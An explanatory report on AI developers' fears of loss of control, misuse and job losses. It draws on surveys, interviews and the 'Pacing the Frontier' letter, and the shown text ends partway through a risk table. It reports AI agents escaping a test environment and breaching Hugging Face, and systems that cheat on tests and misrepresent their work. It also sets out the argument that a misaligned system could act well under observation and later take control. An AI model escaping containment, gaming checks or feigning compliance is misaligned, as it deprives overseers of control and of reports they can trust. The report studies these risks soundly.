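# What AI Developers Fear: Evidence from Surveys and Interviews on Loss of Control, Misuse and Economic Disruption

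## Who AI developers are and how their fears are recorded

AI developers research, build or adapt artificial intelligence (AI) systems in companies, universities or public bodies. Most of the systems at issue today are general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write prose, produce computer code, answer scientific questions or operate a computer. Many developers of these systems have said publicly that they fear some of the effects. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google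 DeepMind and Anthropic.

Developers mostly fear that AI systems might escape human control, that people might use them to do harm, and that they might take away jobs and wages. Developers disagree, sometimes sharply, about which of these deserves the most attention. Only some of this apparent disagreement is real, because studies also differ in whom they surveyed and how they worded the questions.

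### The groups behind the word "developer"

Authors of AI papers are the easiest group to survey, because their papers list their names and often their email addresses. Two of the largest surveys recruited people this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 authors of papers in an online archive, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Not all of the archive's authors build AI models, since they also include scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology.

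Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff work with new models before outsiders do. Many also stand to gain financially from them, and O’Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. Neither author survey separates lab staff's answers from those of other company employees. Grace and colleagues compare industry with academia, and O’Donovan and colleagues compare firms with universities and the public sector.

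Other engineers only build products on large models that another firm has trained, for instance a tool that summarises patients' records for a hospital. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about AI risks, distinguishes developers of general-purpose systems, developers of specialised systems and "deployers" who put systems to use, but the word "developer" often covers all three. Both author surveys leave out engineers who build such products and publish nothing.

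Safety specialists study how AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. People often enter the field because they already think the danger is serious, so their average answer is a poor guide to what developers in general think. Saeri and colleagues required panelists to have experience in a relevant role or publications on AI governance and risk. They warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than their peers.

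Executives speak for their companies as well as themselves, and their warnings can serve commercial or political ends. The groups of researchers, lab employees and senior executives overlap, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, belongs to all three.

### What the fears are

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about loss of control in the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be capable of undermining human oversight, tend to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed where it has the chance to do so.

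A small-scale case occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the environment the company had set up for them and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a press statement, US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) said that Anthropic's models had escaped too. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025. The OpenAI episode still doesn't meet their definition if the company could stop the agents afterwards, and its ability to pause its own work suggests that it could.

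*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader meaning, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control of their food supply or their politics through AI disruption without any machine taking over, and systems far below superhuman ability can cause this. Two developers who both select "loss of control" in a survey may therefore have quite different futures in mind.

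Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a minor failure in an experiment where researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. People who fear losing control of AI largely fear the same mistake in a system powerful enough to resist correction.

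Misuse is harm that people cause with AI. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues use "malicious use" for intentional harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, while other researchers use one term for both. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* warns that "misuse" can become a catch-all when nobody specifies who is misusing what.

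Economic disruption means the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power because AI does work that people were paid to do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT appeared. The fear is of much wider losses. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records that more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others, including executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement on AI and jobs in July 2026.

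Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, though people differ on what counts as catastrophe. Existential risk describes how bad an outcome is, whereas loss of control and misuse describe how it comes about, so the terms can overlap. An engineered pandemic, for example, could in principle be both misuse and an existential risk. Saeri and colleagues had the same problem of overlap with their category "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple failure.

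Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Axios reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Grace and colleagues avoided the term and asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much stricter standard. O'Donovan and colleagues used "AGI" and let respondents decide what it meant.

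Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training their successors. It matters because it could create a feedback loop, in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. In July 2026, frontier-lab staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which opens by stating that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

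### How researchers and reporters collect the fears

In a forecasting survey, researchers ask for a probability or a date. Grace and colleagues asked, for example, how probable it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Researchers can compare numerical answers between groups, and between years if someone repeats the question, but giving a number does not make a respondent a good forecaster. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about their own participants, whose expertise is in AI and whose answers shifted considerably with the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach because, they argue, it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

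Researchers also ask people to rate risks from a list. Grace and colleagues named eleven scenarios, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The answers are easy to compare because everyone rates the same items. But respondents can rate every item as grave, and they have no way to rate risks the researchers left out.

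An open question lets people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team sorted the full set into 51, allowing up to three for each answer. This method can pick up fears that no survey designer had thought of, but it records only the worry a person puts first. Someone who writes "fake news" may fear extinction too. The sorting also takes judgement. One respondent wrote of a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", and the team filed this under misuse, although "the wrong hands" could as easily mean a criminal.

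In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The procedure clears up disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts. Agreement at the end does not mean that the panel is right, and the experts still differed widely on the chance of catastrophic outcomes.

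Interviews give reasons in more depth than surveys do, but from fewer people. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a set of topics but can follow up on unexpected replies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts themes in transcripts of such interviews with researchers. Eighteen transcripts contained the idea that automated AI research would amplify every other risk from AI, and six contained a concern about people losing their jobs or relevance. The second figure counts only the participants who raised the concern, so others may share it.

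A signature on an open letter shows that a person endorses its text. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who fears cyberattacks could both sign that. A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, of whom 267 withheld their names and only 70 left a public comment to explain themselves. A letter also gives no information about the people who did not sign, who may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never seen it.

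Individual testimony is the most detailed evidence and the hardest to generalise from. In a 2026 blog post quoted by Axios, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Because he wrote under his own name, readers know what he is in a position to see and what he stands to gain. Anonymous sources can speak more freely about their employers, but readers must then trust the reporter's choice of whom to quote.

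### Who answers, and who does not

The response rate is the share of invited people who take part. Grace and colleagues contacted people at 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% responded. O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited.

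A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if the people who ignore the survey think differently from those who answer it. This is called non-response bias. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 developers are seriously worried about AI. If 30% of the worried developers and 10% of the rest answer a survey, the researchers receive 60 worried replies and 80 others. They would conclude that 43% of developers are worried, when the true figure is 20%.

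Researchers can partly check whether people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues described their topic vaguely in the invitation, paid participants $50, and later compared a sample of respondents with a sample of nonrespondents. People in industry responded at only 61% of the base rate. This matters for claims about frontier labs, whose staff belong to the group that answered least. The comparison covered traits such as employer, gender and citations, but it could not cover the opinions of people who did not respond.

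### Mean and median

Probability estimates about AI catastrophe are usually lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones. The choice of average then makes a large difference. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer once they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. Here are two invented groups of ten developers, each of whom estimates the chance of a catastrophe:

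| Group | Ten estimates (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 60, 90 | 18% | 5% |

Eight people in each group give identical answers. The last two answers in group B make its mean more than three times group A's, but the medians are the same. The mean was also well above the median in real data from Grace and colleagues, whose question about extinction or disempowerment produced a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The median describes the typical respondent better, but it would not change if the most alarmed tenth of the field doubled their estimates. A third common summary, the share of people who answer 10% or more, is two in ten for both groups, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

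### Likelihood, severity and worry

A person who reports a fear may be reporting how likely they think a harm is, how bad they think it would be, or how much it troubles them. For example, a developer might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% and the chance of mass office layoffs at 70%, while thinking extinction would be worse. Which of the two she worries about more is a separate question, and the answer could depend on her own job, how soon she expects each, or whether she thinks anyone is dealing with it.

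Survey questions often fail to distinguish how severe respondents think an outcome would be from how likely they think it is. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents who called a scenario concerning might have meant that it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that they cannot tell which from the data.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that each risk might cause in the next five years. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

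Each expert on the panel also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24 on that question and twentieth on severity. The gap may be partly because all the experts chose their top concerns from the whole list, but only those who knew a risk well rated its severity.

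## The view that losing control of AI is the gravest danger

After most technological accidents, people can still repair the damage and change the technology. Developers who put loss of control first think that AI could take this ability away, because systems that needed correction would resist it. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) quote the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, who says that developers of ordinary software watch what goes wrong and revise, but who sees a possible future with AI in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

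Some also think this danger would make all the others worse. A frontier-lab scientist interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) called self-improving AI "kind of like a superset worry" because it would increase every capability at once, including the harmful ones.

### The feared sequence

Developers shape an AI system's behaviour through training rather than by writing it out as a list of instructions. They let the system attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust it to do more of what scored well. The score only approximates what they want. If a system is rewarded when a program it writes passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by writing a good program or by finding a trick that makes the tests pass, and training reinforces both. The agent that kept returning to the coin's old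 position made a harmless mistake of a related kind.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, so it is a good guide to how senior people in the field express this fear. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI described them as extremely focused on solving it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They pursued a score by means that OpenAI did not intend, but this falls well short of seeking power.

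The usual argument for how people could lose control of AI is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore behave well under observation to avoid interference, then take control later. Even safety specialists disagree about this argument. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Seven accepted the argument to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have held either view, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics. Some of the 17 were more worried about extreme inequality, failing institutions and a gradual loss of human influence.

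Developers can correct a wrong goal if they notice it, but they expect this to become harder as systems improve. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues to watch for people no longer understanding how a model works at all, or the model no longer reasoning in words they can read. Eventually, the model might do things that people could not understand even if it explained them, much as a ten-year-old could not follow an explanation of how today's language models work.

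Developers could use AI systems to check other AI systems, but Chan and colleagues say that doing this reliably is an unsolved problem. They also report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, wrote of AI in general, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team on oversight, considers the problem tractable but wants more time to solve it. Both comments are in akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list.

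Time may be short because AI is taking over AI research. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the company's model, Claude, produced more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Writing code is only part of research, but Chan and colleagues cite a broader measure from Anthropic. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

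The feedback loop between better AI systems and faster research could accelerate or die out, depending on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Each improvement in AI adds to the effective research workforce, but the next improvement takes more work to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on historical data. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

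Those conditions may not hold. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause such an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and researchers have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

If progress did speed up this much, developers would have far less time to correct mistakes. If a team needed four months to find and repair a flaw in its models, a tenfold speedup would mean that AI made more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time, and the team would end up repairing something obsolete. By then the flawed system may have helped to design its successors, and Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" their development. Staff who no longer do the research themselves may also lose the expertise to notice such problems.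 But AI could also speed up safety research, and Chan and colleagues add that systems may become superhuman in narrow fields long before they do so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

A lab that feared all this could slow down by itself, but its rivals might not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. If its rival races, a lab that slows down loses customers and influence, and if its rival slows down, a lab that races wins the market. Each lab does better to race whatever the other does, so both race and get an outcome they like less than slowing down together. An agreement could solve this, but only if each lab could check that the other was keeping to it.

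The labs have had a little more freedom to pause than this model implies. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated security incidents, although Fortune (2026) reported in September that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Anthropic had called in June for an option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

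Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily and is more afraid of an arms race with China. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, replies to people who consider cooperation with China impossible, arguing that the Chinese government has its own interest in controlling AI. Leading Chinese companies also publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. But a company could keep its strongest models secret while still publishing others, so an agreement would still need some form of inspection. O'Callahan accepts that both sides would need ways to verify an agreement.

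Developers already have real examples of AI gaming a score and of companies racing each other. They have much less direct evidence that automated research will accelerate out of control, the danger that lab employees put at the centre of their July 2026 statement.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The full text, on the statement's official website, is two short paragraphs and a request.

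The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research. They see a danger that "capability development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. They write that society may need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow frontier development as a whole. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

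The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, set a threshold for slowing down later or say who would decide. They do not mention extinction, unemployment or biological weapons. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, linked to his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* when signing. The essay distinguishes between progress on safety, evaluation of risk and restraint in building more capable systems. In those terms, the signatories want restraint to be possible but do not commit themselves to using it.

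Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, found the statement too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either that today's models sometimes break out of test environments or that future AI might replace humanity. thezvi, who quotes him and endorses the statement, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks this was deliberate, since it allowed people to sign despite their different views of the danger.

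Of the 1,134 signatories at launch, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

The signatories are a small share of each company's staff. Andrew Trask compared the list with LinkedIn headcounts on launch day and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signatories work in other parts of the company. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, who are not developers.

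### What the signatories wrote

The table groups the 70 public comments from launch day by the fears they mention. A comment that mentions several fears counts once under each.

| Fear | What counts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Race between labs or countries | Competition as a danger, or as an obstacle to caution | 20 |
| Loss of control | Misaligned AI, or AI beyond human control or oversight | 14 |
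| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, or capabilities that serve harmful purposes too | 7 |
| Concentration of power | Too much power for one company, government or small group | 4 |
| Economic shock | Harm to jobs, or economic disruption | 3 |
| None of these | | 36 |

Some comments are hard to classify. Counting vaguer remarks about oversight or keeping the future human would raise the total for loss of control to about 20.

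More people name the race than the loss of control it could lead to, but eight of the 14 comments about losing control also mention competition. The 36 comments in the last row are mostly about the speed of progress, the need for cooperation or an unspecified catastrophe. One Anthropic employee wrote only "Think of all we love".

Developers who fear losing control of AI often say so bluntly. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety testing platform at Meta, compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against one and says, "You will just lose." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. Another Anthropic employee wrote anonymously that people inside the labs are debating whether AI will advance itself past human control in two years or in four.

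Only about 6% of signatories commented, and they were responding to a text that mentions competition and control but not weapons or jobs. The counts therefore can't show that lab employees in general worry less about misuse or unemployment.

Signatories also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is "yet dangerous", while David Clyde of OpenAI is "quite afraid of all paths" that lack a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely but takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

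They disagree more about what to do. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wants countries to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". An OpenAI colleague who posts as @viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to a future with many superintelligences. Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly designed attempt "could do more harm than good". Sawyer signed because he thinks a planned slowdown would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

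### Interviews on automated AI research

Field and colleagues had interviewed 25 researchers about the same danger a year earlier, in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

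Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They feared it for different reasons, so they can't all be counted as ranking loss of control first. The most common reason was that it would amplify other dangers. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the transcript counts do not support that.

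Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Participants disagreed mainly about how difficult it would be. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

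Participants offered several explanations for the gap between labs and universities. A former frontier-lab researcher said people inside the labs had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. Current lab staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI, whereas a doctoral student said academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that labs depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Some lab participants also said strong believers often leave universities for labs. This movement could explain much of the gap even if working at a lab never changed anyone's mind.

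The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers generally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks, including contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. David Krueger, a co-author, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control to self-improving AI that was not clearly aligned. Only the first author identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

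The interviews also took place before much of the recent automation. Some participants described systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, reported that the best systems could handle AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research, where this progress is clearer, and coming up with good ideas, which many expected to be harder to automate. Chan and colleagues report that AI now predicts which research ideas will succeed more accurately than experts in some situations, so this obstacle may be weakening as well.

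### What a signature proves

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Within two months the letter had more than 50,000 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven answered, and 21 of them spoke to the students directly.

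Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Many signed to make regulators and the public pay attention, and Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

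The signatories' own worries included false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of large technology companies. A few feared human extinction, including James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. All of them believed that companies were developing AI too fast, and a signature on that letter is evidence of little more than that.

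Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was tiny and biased. They contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, plus nearly all the early signatories with links to MIT. Respondents included a psychiatry professor and a philosopher as well as computer scientists, so their reasons may differ from those of frontier-lab staff.

The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories probably agree more closely with their text. It is much shorter, and its warning about losing control is so prominent that they could hardly have missed it. O'Callahan's reason for signing was "I agree with the statement." But the request is more modest than a pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees could sign without being especially afraid or opposing their employer.

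Signing implies that a person thinks uncontrolled acceleration is likely enough to prepare for, but not that they rank it above every other danger. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he was unsure whether automated research was the right thing to pace. The reason he gave for possibly slowing down was that many AI capabilities are "dual use", meaning that people can use them for harm as well as good.

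## The view that harmful use by people is the greater danger

Achiam's concern about dual-use abilities points to a different fear, that people will do terrible things with AI that works as intended. For AI to escape human control, a system has to acquire a wrong goal, get past its overseers and find an opportunity, whereas harmful use requires only a capable system and someone who wants to rob, kill or dominate others. There have always been many such people.

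Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a system that does what its user wants will also do so for a user with bad intentions. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) therefore separates the threat of a very advanced, misaligned AI acting independently from the threat of people using a very advanced, aligned one to cause harm. Criminals already use much weaker systems. A member of Saeri and colleagues' expert panel who sees the results of security tests on AI projects reported that attackers now sell AI-enabled tools as a service. These tools find vulnerabilities, help write malicious code and tailor attacks to individual victims.

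Developers who worry most about loss of control can accept all this and reply that society recovers from crime. Police arrest criminals, and defenders can use AI too. Another panellist compared AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people cannot prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. The comparison works less well for an engineered pandemic, or for a dictatorship that can watch everyone all the time. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could do irreversible damage with AI before AI could do it on its own.

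Some developers fear both loss of control and misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from January 2026, Amodei asks how a civilisation can get through this stage without destroying itself. Gizmodo quotes the essay's thought experiment about a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei lists what a national security adviser should fear about this country, and separates "autonomy risks" from "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". In the two misuse cases, the country follows orders, and the danger comes from the people who give them. Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei had been warning about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons for years.

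### The people developers have in mind

The most specific evidence from lab staff about misuse by criminals and terrorists concerns biology. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran "uplift" trials, graded by biosecurity experts, to measure how much the model, without its safeguards, would help a novice trying to create a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Kaplan thought someone might be able to use such help to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu.

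Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections, including measures to stop it from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks. NBC DFW reported that the company called this a precaution and had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Making a working weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so a good score in a trial does not show that someone could make one. But the trials measured a model from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how much newer models could help a novice.

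Developers cannot simply delete the dangerous knowledge, because scientists want it too. Anthropic (2025) describes AI as "fundamentally a dual-use technology" and gives examples of biologists using Claude to analyse data and automate the design of experiments. Safeguards also offer little protection if someone steals the model and removes them. TIME reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state hackers when it released Opus 4.

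A state can also buy access. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatories, almost 400 of them at Google. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

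The signatories asked their leaders to keep refusing to allow "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* describes another letter, in which more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, asked the company to reject all classified military work. The letter warned that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge.

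That last concern separates governments from criminals in this argument. A lab can block a criminal's requests and close the account, but a government can negotiate the removal of restrictions and then keep its use of the model secret. The letters are good evidence that many lab employees object to particular military uses, but weaker evidence about which danger employees fear most, since someone can oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds without expecting a catastrophe.

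The fear of surveillance is largely that AI will make it cheaper. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but that many authoritarian governments could not afford to use the data efficiently. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and adds that such practices also spread outside countries with a history of authoritarian rule. A government that can monitor messages without thousands of human readers no longer depends on people's willingness to do that work. Saeri and colleagues cite a broader version of this argument, in which workers, consumers and voters lose influence over the powerful as AI replaces their labour and judgement.

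AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Andrew Barto, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec about the worry that propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how a chatbot could befriend a user, learn personal details and use them to persuade. It also describes how governments could build supposed fact-checking systems that suppress true information.

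Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei called AI companies the next tier of risk after states. A panellist in the Delphi study imagined the three largest AI companies accumulating a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. This would not require anyone to break into a system, and it could be legal, depending on the country.

### How experts rank these dangers

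The June 2026 report by Saeri and colleagues can be used to compare these fears, but it mostly records the views of people who study AI risk. Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations and 12 in government. Nine worked at frontier AI companies and 30 at other companies. Some of the academics may also build AI systems, but the report doesn't count them separately.

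Some experts changed their ratings after reading the panel's comments. One revised their scores for competition between developers after concluding that severe harm could follow when companies cut corners on safety. In the second and third rounds, however, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a rating unchanged.

The table shows the five risks that experts most often included among their top three concerns for 2025–2030, with average severity if nobody adds new safeguards.

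| Risk | What it covers | Share choosing it | Severity (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware | 26.8% | 3.49 |
| Power centralisation | Power and wealth collecting in the hands of those who control AI | 23.5% | 3.47 |
| Disinformation and influence | Propaganda, surveillance and censorship on a large scale | 22.1% | Outside the top five |
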